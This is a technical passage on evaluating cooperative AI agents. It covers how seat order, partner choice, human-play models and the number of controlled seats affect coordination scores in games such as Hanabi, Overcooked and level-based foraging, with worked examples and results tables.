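The equal-weight mean treats every seat as equally important, even one that the candidate will rarely occupy. It is a reasonable default for a benchmark, whose designers can't know how people will use the agents. The cross-play formulas also give each seating the same weight.

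A deployment-weighted mean treats every future game as equally important. If the candidate will play a share $w$ of its games in seat 1, X's expected score is $90w + 40(1-w)$ points, which exceeds 70 when $w$ is above 60%. The ranking therefore depends on how well the evaluator can predict the agent's use. If the agent's owner can always choose its seat, X is the better choice because it never has to play in seat 2.

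Scoring a candidate by its worst seat protects the people who work with it in that seat. An average across seats can hide poor results in one seat if the others go well. Worst-seat scoring makes sense when a failure has serious consequences, or when the candidate must take whichever seat is free.

One drawback of scoring a candidate by its worst seat is that some seats may be harder than others. If no agent could earn more than 50 points in seat 2, almost every candidate's worst score would come from that seat, and results in seat 1 would hardly count.

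The other drawback is that the lowest of several uncertain measurements tends to be too low. Suppose Y's true average is 70 in both seats and each measured seat score has a standard error of 5 points. The lower measurement will average about 67, and with five such seats the lowest will average about 64. The rule therefore penalises an evenly skilled candidate for measurement error, and the penalty grows with the number of seats.

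No single rule for combining seat scores suits every purpose, so it is best to publish each seat's score alongside any combined figure. Readers can then apply their own weights.

### Moving the candidate also moves the partner

X's scores of 90 in seat 1 and 40 in seat 2 don't prove that X is bad at the job in seat 2. In a two-player game, X can move to seat 2 only if its partner moves to seat 1, and the partner might be the one that plays worse in its new seat.

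A simple model shows the problem. Let $b$ be a baseline for the task, $c_1$ and $c_2$ what the candidate adds in each seat, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ what the partner adds. The two scores are

$$S_1 = b + c_1 + p_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad S_2 = b + p_1 + c_2,$$

and the difference between them is

$$S_1 - S_2 = (c_1 - c_2) + (p_2 - p_1).$$

For X this difference is 50 points. X may be 50 points better in seat 1 than in seat 2, or it may be equally good in both while its partner is 50 points worse in seat 1. Any mixture of the two fits equally well. Adding partners with the same weakness doesn't help, because $p_1$ and $p_2$ become averages over the pool and the difference between them remains.

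Gessler and colleagues devised the Button Game, a small game in which an agent's partner can be entirely to blame for a low score. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the number is odd for one animal and even for the other. Bob sees only the bulb and guesses the animal. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

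The researchers trained ten pairs in self-play. Each Bob learned to read the bulbs its own Alice lit, but failed with other partners. A Bob trained instead with an Alice that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

Suppose a candidate takes Alice's seat and plays with one of the self-play Bobs. If this Bob guesses at random whenever he sees an unfamiliar bulb, the team averages 0 points with any button he doesn't know. The candidate can't tell in advance which button he knows, and every button conveys the answer equally well, so we learn little about the candidate from a score of 0 in Alice's seat. The same score in Bob's seat would be the candidate's own fault, since every Alice gives it all the information it needs.

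An evaluator can remove the partner's effect by comparing two candidates on identical seatings. When X and Y each sit in seat 1 with the same partner in seat 2, both scores contain the same $b$ and $p_2$, which cancel when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. X adds 20 points more than Y in seat 1 and 30 fewer in seat 2, whatever the partner's strengths are. If Y had also scored about 90 and 40, the evaluator would have learned nothing about X in particular from its low score in seat 2.

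The comparison doesn't measure how good either candidate is in absolute terms. Y could be 30 points better in seat 2 than in seat 1 and still get equal scores, if its partners are 30 points worse in seat 1 than in seat 2. The cancellation is exact only if the contributions add up as in the model. But X may coordinate badly with one partner and well with another, so its 20-point advantage may change with the pool of partners.

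Yang and colleagues wanted to know how much their candidates lost by seeing only part of the kitchen, so they retrained three methods with a full view. Because their 12 partners varied widely in skill, they tested both versions with the same ones. One method, GOAT, surprisingly scored lower with a full view (103.0) than with a local one (165.5), and weaker test partners can't explain the drop. The researchers suspect that GOAT had trained with partners that saw everything and was unprepared for partners with a limited view, which search and wait.

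If one candidate's game crashes, the evaluator should replay it or drop that seating for every candidate, so that all candidates are scored on the same seatings.

The confound is weaker in larger teams, where the candidate can swap seats with one partner while the others stay where they are. That partner's change of seat can still affect the difference between the candidate's two scores.

### Who opens the conversation

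Researchers can use language models to test the effect of turn order alone. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of models to find a route through a 6×6 maze. Each model received a text map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The models could write to each other however they liked for up to 50 turns, but both had to agree before making a move. Because the hidden squares were chosen at random, neither seat had better information by design, and the consistent difference between the seats was that one model wrote first.

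A separate model read each conversation and extracted the agreed route. The score was the share of the shortest route that the pair had completed. If the shortest route was 8 steps and the pair stopped 2 steps from the goal, for example, it scored $(8-2)/8 = 0.75$. The score could fall below zero if the pair ended up farther away than it began. Each pairing had at least 50 conversations in each order, and these are some of the average scores:

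| Pair | First-named model opens | Second-named model opens |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and gpt-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| grok-3-mini and gpt-4.1-mini | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| gemini-2.5-flash and claude-sonnet-4 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| grok-3-mini and gpt-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| gpt-5-mini and gpt-4.1 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| o3 and gpt-4.1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Order made a large difference for some pairs and none for others. Grok-3-mini and gpt-4.1-mini reached the goal in 63% of conversations when grok-3-mini opened, but in only 18% when gpt-4.1-mini did. The last pair in the table scored close to the maximum of 1, which left little room for an effect. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the sizes of the gaps may be different for the much stronger models that now exist.

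The results also contain a real case of the reversal between X and Y. With gpt-4.1 as the partner, grok-3-mini scores higher than gpt-5-mini when the candidate opens (0.82 to 0.71) but lower when gpt-4.1 opens (0.66 to 0.76). Averaged over both orders, they are nearly level at 0.74 and 0.735. Given the reported 95% intervals, the gap in each order is slightly larger than one would expect from chance. But this comparison was picked from dozens, and a few reversals of this size could arise by luck.

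Weighting the scores by how often each model will open the conversation in use could break the tie. Davidson and colleagues point out that people usually lead when they work with AI. If a model opens only one conversation in ten, the weighted scores are about 0.68 for grok-3-mini and 0.76 for gpt-5-mini. This assumes that a person would open much as gpt-4.1 does, which the maze experiments didn't test.

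The seat-partner confound applies here too. The pair of o3 and gpt-4.1-mini may do better when o3 opens because o3 is good at opening, or because gpt-4.1-mini is better at replying than at opening. The messages suggest that the opening itself matters. In Davidson and colleagues' example, o3 opened by setting out a coordinate system, stating its position, asking for the missing squares and proposing a move. When gpt-4.1-mini went first, it explained the map symbols but proposed no coordinates, and o3 partly copied its style and planned only a short way ahead.

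In a further test, o3 opened a conversation with gpt-4.1-mini and was then replaced by a second copy of gpt-4.1-mini. A single message from o3 raised the score well above the 0.39 that two copies of gpt-4.1-mini achieve on their own. At that point o3 had seen only its own half of the map, so it couldn't have given away the whole route. In the reverse test, two weak models began and o3 took over from one of them. This helped less the longer the weak models had been talking.

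## Choosing the partners

Even after a candidate has played every seat equally often, its score depends on who sat in the other seats. Off-belief learning, a training method for Hanabi agents, shows how large the effect can be. The method makes an agent interpret earlier moves as if a fixed reference policy had made them, which discourages private meanings for hints. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, and Chirra and colleagues tested such agents with four kinds of partner:

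| Partners | Average score out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Other runs of the same method | 23.8 |
| Bots trained on human games | 19.7 |
| A bot that follows a convention of human players | 5.2 |
| Agents trained by ordinary self-play | 3.8 |

The last result comes from Hui and colleagues, and the middle two come from Chirra and colleagues. The two studies' scores with other runs of the method were almost the same (23.80 and 23.76), so their agents were probably about equally good.

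A score over a whole pool is a weighted average of results like these:

$$S(\pi) = \sum_k w_k \, J(\pi, P_k)$$

Here $P_k$ is one set of partners and $w_k$ is its share of the games. Evaluators usually give every partner the same weight, so ten nearly identical partners together count ten times as much as one unusual partner.

### Hand-written partners

A hand-written partner, or heuristic, follows rules that its author chose. *JaxAHT* contains 12 such strategies for level-based foraging. Six decide before the game starts what order to collect the food in, for example row by row. Five choose each item during the game, for example the one nearest to them. The last one waits until its teammate is next to an item, then comes to help.

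Because the evaluator knows the rules each partner follows, failures are fairly easy to interpret. If a candidate does badly with the row-by-row partner, the evaluator can check whether it went to the wrong items or arrived too late. For some of these partners, the researchers could also program an ideal teammate, so they know the exact maximum score.

Success with a hand-written partner shows that the candidate can handle that behaviour, but not that anyone else behaves that way. Real partners make mistakes, so Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the hand-written cooks in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* adjustable faults, including a chance of standing idle, picking up the wrong ingredient or abandoning a task. This makes the cooks less predictable, though whoever writes them still decides which mistakes are possible.

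### Other training runs of the same algorithm

Partners from other training runs are easy to obtain and good for exposing arbitrary conventions, as the Hanabi experiments showed. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which four agents start in the middle of a 5×5 grid and must each reach a different one of four goals, so there are 24 ways to divide the goals among them. Teams trained by plain self-play averaged 990 points, but teams of agents from different runs (cross-play) averaged only 77. The paper's method, which trains an agent with partners that avoid certain squares, scored 982 in self-play and 957 in cross-play.

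A high cross-play score shows that the method doesn't depend on chance events in one training run. But all the runs share the same code and settings. If these give every agent the same odd habit, the agents will still work well together and the test won't reveal it.

Wolski and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They trained agents to play Yokai, a game in which players secretly look at face-down cards and move them into colour groups. They used Other-Play, a method that shuffles a game's interchangeable labels during training so that agents can't build conventions on them. They made 22 implementations by varying details such as the type of neural network, its starting weights and the learning-rate schedule, and ran each one eight times to produce 176 policies.

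They then calculated *cross-implementation cross-play*. For two different implementations $\mathcal{L}_k$ and $\mathcal{L}_m$ with $S$ runs each, it is

$$XIXP(\mathcal{L}_k, \mathcal{L}_m) = \frac{1}{S^2} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \sum_{j=1}^{S} XP(\pi_{k_i}, \pi_{m_j}),$$

where $\pi_{k_i}$ is the policy from run $i$ of implementation $k$. With eight runs, this averages 64 pairings. The mean score was 4.89 for partners from the same implementation and 4.85 for partners from different ones. Other runs were therefore a reasonable substitute for other implementations in this experiment.

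The researchers had first discarded 11 of the 22 implementations because their average self-play score was below 5. This is defensible, since a developer would notice and try to fix such a low score, but it limits the finding to implementations that work. The 95% interval around 4.89 runs from 4.61 to 5.17, so the study could have missed a difference of 0.1 or 0.2.

One team also produced all the variants. Independent teams might misread a method's description, or fill its gaps in ways that this team didn't think to vary. The study covers only one game, one underlying learning algorithm and one coordination method. Its finding may not extend to plain self-play, where Forkel and colleagues found that the bonus for random choices alone can make a large difference.

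### Other algorithms and other language models

Partners from other algorithms are a harder test, because they may rely on conventions that no run of the candidate's algorithm would produce. Hui and colleagues paired each candidate with 40 Hanabi agents from four self-play methods. Three methods that train with a varied population of partners averaged 14.1 to 16.0 points. Off-belief learning averaged 3.8, and the researchers concluded that it lacks genuine zero-shot coordination ability.

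Off-belief learning can work with some strangers, since it scored 19.7 points with bots trained on human games. Its low score with ordinary self-play agents shows that it is a poor choice for a team of them, where the population methods do much better. That score doesn't show that it fails with strangers in general, because many self-play agents use private codes that no stranger could know in advance, and off-belief learning deliberately avoids such codes.

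The mix of partners in the pool also affects the average score. Hui and colleagues found that some of the 40 agents were easy partners for every candidate they compared, while others were consistently difficult. An evaluator could therefore raise every candidate's score by adding more of the easy partners.

The equivalent test for language models is to pair models from different companies. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used a game much like the Button Game, but Alice has only one light to signal with. She can instead give up 5 points to let Bob see the cat or dog. A correct guess still earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Since nothing in the rules links the light to either animal, the safe choice is to show Bob the animal and finish with 5 points.

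In one game between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, Gemini used the light to mean "cat" and GPT read it as "dog". Each model described its choice as usual or natural. Gemini coordinated well with itself, so pairing it only with copies of itself would have hidden the problem.

Small changes in wording also affected the models. When the researchers replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light, the GPT models chose the safe option more often. Translating the instructions into German changed some models' choices too. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol paid to reveal the animal much less often than GPT-5.2. To make such a test repeatable, the evaluator has to record the exact model, prompt and language.

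### Partners that adapt

A candidate can do well with stubborn partners by always following them, but it may miss a chance to do better when its partners can adapt. *ConventionPlay* compares this situation to two strangers who each speak several languages and have to find the best one they share.

Suppose a team earns 10 points for meeting at a red landmark, 6 for a blue one and 3 for a green one, and the partner can only go to blue or green. A candidate that insists on red earns nothing, and one that follows the partner's first move may end up at green. The best approach is to try red, notice that the partner isn't coming, and lead it to blue.

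*ConventionPlay* tested this ability in a repeated matching game and in a game where two agents meet at a landmark. Some test partners always followed one convention, while others had learned to adapt to a limited set of conventions. The scores are percentages of the highest return possible with each partner.

When the landmarks had different values, four training methods scored similarly with the fixed partners, between 92.6% and 96.1%. With the adaptive partners, their scores ranged from 74.2% to 88.8%. The *ConventionPlay* agent, which had trained with followers that knew only some of the conventions, scored highest. When all landmarks were equally valuable, every method scored at least 98% with the adaptive partners, because an agent gained nothing by leading.

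In the matching game with unequal values, self-play would have given a misleading ranking. The *ConventionPlay* agent had the lowest self-play score of the four agents, at 60.4%, but the highest score with both fixed and adaptive partners.

Success with adaptive partners shows that a candidate can find out what its partner is able to do and lead the partner to do it. But the winner had an advantage in this experiment, because the test partners came from the same kind of procedure as the followers it trained with. The experiment also had only three training runs per method. People may be slower than these partners to give up a habit, or may change their minds for reasons unrelated to the candidate.

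### Models of human play and people

Researchers often build a model of human play to test whether an agent could work with people. The simplest approach is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict what a person would do in each situation. *JaxAHT* uses this method for Overcooked, with models trained on the human games that Carroll and colleagues released.

For level-based foraging, the library's developers collected new data by paying 180 people to play ten short games each with various bots. The first two games were practice, leaving 1,440 recorded games. To remove people who weren't making an effort, they excluded anyone whose actions failed more than 35% of the time, who stood still for more than 15% of their actions, or who scored zero in at least five of the eight recorded games. This left 1,299 games. The rule probably removed some careless players, but it could also have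 removed confused beginners or cautious people who waited for the other player to lead.

Hanabi has a more elaborate set of human models. In 2025, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues released the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2). According to Chirra and colleagues, its bots learned from more than 147,000 human games. Developers can reach the bots only through an online testing service, which makes it harder to train an agent directly on the test.

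A good score with bots trained on human games shows that a candidate can work with the habits recorded in those games. It can't show how a person would respond to a partner that plays unlike anyone in the data, because the bots had few relevant examples to learn from. A person might be puzzled, work out what the strange moves mean, or lose patience.

Tests with people directly measure how well an agent works with human partners, but only for the kind of people who take part. Strangers recruited online for a short foraging game may have little in common with experienced Hanabi players who know a shared set of hints. People also compensate for a poor teammate, so a team can do well because the person did most of the work. Participants remember earlier games, so the evaluator should vary the order in which they meet the candidate agents.

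### Specialists, generalists and partners that wait

Partners also differ in the jobs they do. The hand-written Overcooked partners in *JaxAHT* include an onion specialist, which fills the pots, and a plate specialist, which serves the soup. A third type does the whole job itself.

A pool with too many specialists of one type rewards candidates that happen to do the opposite job. Suppose a team earns 100 points when one cook fills the pots and the other serves, and 0 when both do the same job. One candidate always serves and another always fills pots. A third watches its partner and then does the other job. Watching takes time, so this adaptable candidate earns 80 points with either specialist.

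| Pool | Always serves | Always fills pots | Adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% onion specialists, 50% plate specialists | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| 90% onion specialists, 10% plate specialists | 90 | 10 | 80 |

In the second pool, the candidate that always serves ranks first even though it ignores its partner. It averages $100q$ points, where $q$ is the share of onion specialists, so it beats the adaptable candidate whenever $q$ is above 80%.

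Generalist partners hide the same weakness because they quickly take whichever job is missing, which lets both inflexible candidates earn close to 100 points. Partners that do everything themselves also make candidates harder to tell apart. If every candidate earns 70 points with them and they make up half the pool, all the differences between candidates' scores shrink by half.

A candidate scores better with a partner that waits if it takes the lead. Two copies of the waiting forager could stand still for the whole game, each waiting for the other to move first, yet either would work well with a partner that chooses an item and goes there. With a partner that follows a fixed order of items, a candidate scores better by following. If an evaluator gave equal weight to the 12 foraging strategies in *JaxAHT*, the waiting one would count for about 8% of the score, so a candidate that never takes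 the lead could still come near the top.

Some of the partners in Jing and colleagues' benchmark can be set to hinder their teammates. One version blocks narrow passages, another picks things up and leaves them on counters, and a third wanders into its partner's half of the kitchen. These partners help test whether a candidate can limit the damage, but a few of them can greatly lower its average score.

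The evaluator can avoid most of these problems by averaging within each role first and then choosing how much each role should count.

### Building and checking a pool

The easiest way to build a large pool of partners is to run a learning algorithm several times and save the agents at different stages of training. Later versions are more skilled than early ones, so the pool covers a range of ability. But the agents may still divide the work in similar ways.

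Other methods create variety on purpose. BRDiv, one of the algorithms behind the learned partners in *JaxAHT*, trains each partner together with its own best response. It rewards the partner for scoring highly with that best response and poorly with the best responses to other partners. A partner may therefore learn to recognise an unfamiliar teammate and deliberately lower the team's score, so a candidate's low score with that partner is weak evidence of poor teamwork. CoMeDi, another of these algorithms, reduces the problem by also training partners to keep cooperating from positions where two conventions have partly clashed.

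Most pools then go through a competence filter. For the learned partners in their benchmark, Jing and colleagues obtained 50 agents by saving each of ten training runs at five stages. They kept the agents with an average return above 20 during training and drew 20 of those at random. Like the minimum score in the 2010 test, this filter measures how well an agent did with its own teammates, so an agent that passes may still not be a reasonable partner for others.

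A test partner should also be *held out*, meaning the candidate has never trained with it. Developers can still fit an agent to the test indirectly if they try many settings and keep the one that scores best with the test partners. *JaxAHT* therefore uses one group of partners for training, a second for choosing settings and a third for the final test. Even so, some candidates trained with CoMeDi partners and were then tested with new partners of the same kind.

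ZSC-Eval, a toolkit that Wang, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024, selects partners by the diversity of the best responses to them. Two partners count as different if the candidate would have to play differently with each. Counting differences in the partners' own behaviour isn't enough to tell whether a pool is diverse, because two onion specialists may take different routes and still need the same help.

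A small invented example shows how this works. Each row is a partner, and each column is a policy trained to work with one of them:

| | Best response to Onion 1 | Best response to Onion 2 | Best response to Plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Onion 1** | 100 | 97 | 10 |
| **Onion 2** | 98 | 100 | 12 |
| **Plate** | 8 | 11 | 100 |

The first two policies, both onion specialists, are almost interchangeable, so the three partners in this pool pose only two kinds of challenge. Averaging scores equally across the partners would give the onion specialists two thirds of the weight.

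*JaxAHT* reports tables like this for its own suite. Most partners scored highest with the best response trained for them, as they should in a diverse pool. Some groups of partners also did well with one another's best responses, especially agents trained with the same plain learning algorithm.

A best response may fail with a partner that behaves only slightly differently, so the developers added a second check. They trained a classifier to recognise each pair from its recorded moves. In an Overcooked kitchen, the recordings of different pairs formed mostly separate clusters, which suggests that the partners do behave differently.

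The suite's partners also differ widely in strength, so the library adjusts each score by an estimate of the best return possible with that partner. Even after this adjustment, no training method was best on every task. COLE, one of the weakest methods overall, did best with partners from the plain learning algorithm, probably because it had trained with similar agents. A pool of mostly those partners would have made it look much better.

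### Learned partners in training and hand-written ones in the test

Jing and colleagues made the difference between training and test partners unusually large. Their candidates trained on recorded OvercookedV2 games with 80 learned partners and were tested with four families of hand-written cooks. In most comparisons, the hand-written cooks chose a different action from the learned partners in more than half of the situations.

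The candidates were sequence models, which predict the next action from a long record of earlier play. One of them, Algorithm Distillation, was trained on recordings of other agents as they improved. It was meant to improve in the same way over a series of games with a new partner, without further training.

Across six familiar kitchens, Algorithm Distillation averaged 8.1 points, while a second sequence model and a candidate that moved at random each averaged 7.4. The scores did not clearly rise over 100 games with the same partner.

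These averages depend heavily on what the partners could do alone. In four of the six kitchens, both sequence models scored 40 with the most capable family of cooks. The random candidate scored between 35 and 40 with the same cooks, so the partner must have done nearly all the work. With the two least cooperative families, both models scored 0 in those kitchens. Neither result is much use for judging the candidates' teamwork.

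In one of the two other kitchens, the sequence models averaged −7.9 and −15.9 points, against 0 for random play. Their scores were negative because they delivered wrong dishes, for which the game deducts points.

The researchers also tested the models with learned partners they hadn't met. Scores in familiar kitchens were moderately higher than with the hand-written cooks, but the models still didn't improve much from game to game. The unfamiliar kind of partner may therefore explain part of the low scores, but not the failure to adapt. The difference in scores could also reflect the partners' ability, because the learned partners had passed a competence filter and some of the hand-written ones were designed to contribute very little.

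### Coding agents as candidates and partners

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues reported much better results from their coding agents, the language models that write policies as programs. Each model had a description of the game and up to two hours, but no access to the internet, the game's source code or programs from other sessions. It could test its program with copies of that program or, as Claude Fable 5.1 did, with other partners that it wrote.

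Each language model wrote six programs in separate sessions, with differently worded instructions. The programs played without further help from the model. The table compares their results in six OvercookedV2 kitchens with the best cross-play score among four earlier training methods. For the two coding agents, it lists the self-play score first and the cross-play score second.

| Kitchen | Best earlier cross-play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
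|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 112 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 62 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 46 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 6 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | 6 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | 23 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |

In the last two kitchens, the cooks have to establish a convention during the game, so the programs must be able to adapt to each other. The coding agents also did well in Yokai. With nine cards and perfect memory, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 7.3 points in cross-play and Claude Fable 5.1's averaged 7.0, compared with 4.8 for the best earlier method. In a version with imperfect memory, they averaged 6.5 and 6.9, compared with 5.7 for people over 25 games.

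These tests still mostly pair runs of one method, and the runs have more in common than usual because the same model, with the same training data, wrote all the GPT-6 Astra programs. Those programs may work well together because they draw on the same knowledge. But programs by different models also worked well together, and the best pairing was between programs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

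The researchers checked whether the models had memorised the kitchens. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six, but both Claude models named them all. No model could reproduce a layout exactly, and the programs also did well in two newly designed kitchens, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the results. Models from different companies still learn from much of the same text, which may help them choose compatible strategies, just as shared common sense helps people.

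The Hanabi test used less closely related partners, including a pair of AH2AC2 bots and a program called Will-Hanabi. Will-Hanabi follows the H-group conventions, a set of rules that human players use to interpret hints.

| Candidate | Other runs | AH2AC2 bots | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with a large bonus for random choices | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
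| Claude Fable 5.1, without the conventions | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with the conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The agent with the best score in the first column has the worst scores in the other two. Cross-play between runs had shown that its conventions were consistent, but it had not shown whether other partners used them.

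Giving Claude Fable 5.1 a description of the H-group conventions raised its score with Will-Hanabi by more than 5 points. Play with this description is no longer strictly ad hoc teamwork, because the candidate and its partner have in effect agreed on their signals before the game. The same description slightly lowered the score with the AH2AC2 bots.

The network in the last row also had access to the conventions. It trained in self-play, with a penalty for departing from the moves GPT-6 Astra's program would choose. This training combined the high self-play scores of neural networks with conventions that other players understand.

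### Broad pools or realistic ones

Chirra and colleagues object to the usual practice of testing an agent with a large, diverse pool of held-out partners. Such partners may be new to the agent and different from one another, yet unlike anyone it will meet in use. The researchers therefore used only bots derived from human play in their own held-out tests.

The 40 self-play agents in Hui and colleagues' study support this objection. Few people would play Hanabi like those agents, so adding another 40 of them would measure a candidate's average score with such agents more precisely, but wouldn't make that average a better prediction of how the candidate will do with people.

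But a realistic pool can also be misleading if it is narrow. The AH2AC2 bots and Will-Hanabi both reflect human play, yet off-belief learning scored 19.70 with the AH2AC2 bots and 5.19 with Will-Hanabi. An evaluator who used only the AH2AC2 bots would have thought the method worked nearly as well with people as with agents trained the same way, and one who used only Will-Hanabi would have thought it almost useless.

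A broad pool also helps when the future partners are unknown. Reporting a separate score for each kind of partner, as for each seat, lets users apply their own weights. This works only if the pool contains partners similar to the real ones, which is a good reason to include several human conventions and several roles before adding more runs of the same algorithm.

For example, off-belief learning scores 0.36 points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 without the conventions when partnered with the AH2AC2 bots, but 9.68 points lower with Will-Hanabi. If every future partner played like one or the other, off-belief learning would score higher on average only if more than 96% of them played like the AH2AC2 bots.

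## When the candidate controls several seats

The tests described so far give the candidate one seat, but designers often supply several members of a team, as in the simulated RoboCup events. A warehouse may run three robots from one company alongside two from another. In such teams, the candidate's score also depends on how many seats it fills.

Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024), in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, define the general case. A team has $M$ members. The candidate's designer controls $N$ of them, and the other $M-N$ are partners. At the start of each game, a sampling procedure $X$ draws a new $N$ and then chooses the agents. The designer has no say in $X$ and looks for the policies that earn the most on average:

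$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{B \sim X}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters of the controlled agents' policies, and $B$ is the team that $X$ has drawn. The team earns reward $r_t$ at step $t$, and $T$ is the maximum length of the game. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can give later rewards less weight.

When $N = 1$, this is the setting of the 2010 test, in which one agent joins a team of strangers. If $N$ equaled $M$, the candidate would control every seat and the problem would become ordinary team play, but the sampling procedure always leaves at least one seat to a partner.

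For an evaluator, $N$ is one more thing to average over. If $J_N$ is the expected return with $N$ controlled agents and $q_N$ is the share of games with that number, the overall score is

$$S = \sum_N q_N J_N.$$

### Copies can help or hurt

Copies of one agent share its conventions, so a score can rise with $N$ even if the candidate ignores its partners. Suppose five agents each choose A or B, and the score is the share of the team's ten pairs whose choices match. The candidate always plays A. Half the agents in the partner pool always play A, and the rest always play B.

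| $N$ | Pairs of copies | Pairs of a copy and a partner | Pairs of partners | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

A copy and a partner match half the time at every $N$. The score doubles only because more of the pairs consist of two copies, which always match.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, make a similar split for any task. They divide a team's value among all the groups its members could form. Groups made up only of controlled agents account for "internal cooperation", and groups with at least one uncontrolled agent account for "external teamwork". A team of five has 31 possible groups. Only one is internal when $N = 1$, but 15 are when $N = 4$. The external part doesn't measure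 only how the candidate treats uncontrolled agents, because it also includes groups made up entirely of them.

An evaluator can check for shared conventions by filling the $N$ seats with agents from separate training runs of the candidate's algorithm. If the score drops, the copies were relying on conventions that one run had settled on by chance. The score can also rise with the number of seats the candidate controls for other reasons. A strong player adds more when it fills more seats, and an agent that helps only copies of itself would also do better with more of them.

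More copies can also lower the score. Wang and colleagues show this with a game in which three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. The uncontrolled agents choose 1 with probability 1/3. If there is one controlled agent and it chooses 1 with probability $p$, the chance of winning is

$$(1-p)\cdot 2\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} \;+\; p\cdot\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{4}{9}.$$

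The first term covers the case where the candidate chooses 0 and exactly one partner chooses 1. The second covers the case where the candidate chooses 1 and both partners choose 0. Their sum does not depend on $p$, so a test with $N = 1$ gives every policy the same score.

With two copies of the candidate and one partner, the chance of winning is $(1-p)(\tfrac{1}{3}+p)$. Two copies that always choose 1 never win, and two that always choose 0 win a third of the time. The best value of $p$ is 1/3, which brings the chance back to 4/9. But a pair in which one agent always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1 wins whenever the partner chooses 0, which is 2/3 of the time.

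The researchers then trained agents on 25 rounds of this game, with 3 points for each win. An agent trained only for $N = 1$ averaged 33.4 points when one copy played with two partners, which is about the most anyone can expect. When two copies played with one partner, they averaged 22.5. Agents trained for a changing $N$ also averaged about 33.5 with two partners, but they averaged 48.9 with one partner, where the best possible average is 50.

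### How often each $N$ should occur

Seat rotation gets a new complication when several seats hold identical copies, because swapping two copies changes nothing. The evaluator chooses $N$ of the $M$ seats for the candidate and then seats different partners in the rest. With $n$ partners in the pool, the number of seatings is

$$\binom{M}{N} \times \frac{n!}{(n-M+N)!}.$$

For five seats and ten partners, the count falls steeply from the 25,200 seatings of a candidate with one seat:

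| $N$ | Choices of seats for the candidate | Ways to seat the partners | Seatings | Share of all seatings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5,040 | 25,200 | 75.6% |
| 2 | 10 | 720 | 7,200 | 21.6% |
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 900 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.003% |

An evaluator who drew seatings at random from the full list would therefore get $N = 1$ or $N = 2$ in 97% of games, and $N = 4$ about once in 670. The imbalance grows with the pool, and with 100 partners, $N = 1$ accounts for 98% of the seatings. Adding partners to a test would change how much each $N$ counts, even if the evaluator didn't intend it.

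The choice can decide which candidate wins. Suppose candidate P adapts well but gains nothing from copies of itself, while Q depends on them:

| | $N=1$ | $N=2$ | $N=3$ | $N=4$ | Equal weight for each $N$ | Equal weight for each seating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Q** | 40 | 55 | 75 | 90 | 65 | 44 |

An evaluator can sometimes base the weights on the intended use. Suppose a company makes 20% of the robots in a region, and robots are randomly grouped into teams of five. A robot from this company would have no teammate of its own make in 41% of its teams, exactly one in another 41%, and two or more in 18%. If the company's share rose to 80%, the robot would have two or more such teammates in 97% of its teams.

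Often nobody knows what share of the seats the candidate will control. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) give the example of a self-driving car manufacturer, whose cars may be a small minority on the road or quickly become the majority. It is then safest to report the score for each $N$ separately, as with seats and kinds of partner.

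### Visitors and residents

Melting Pot, a test suite by Leibo and colleagues, has separate scenarios in which the candidate controls a minority of the agents (*visitor* mode) or a majority (*resident* mode). The score is the average return of the controlled agents alone. This matters because most of the games have mixed incentives, so members of a team can earn different amounts.

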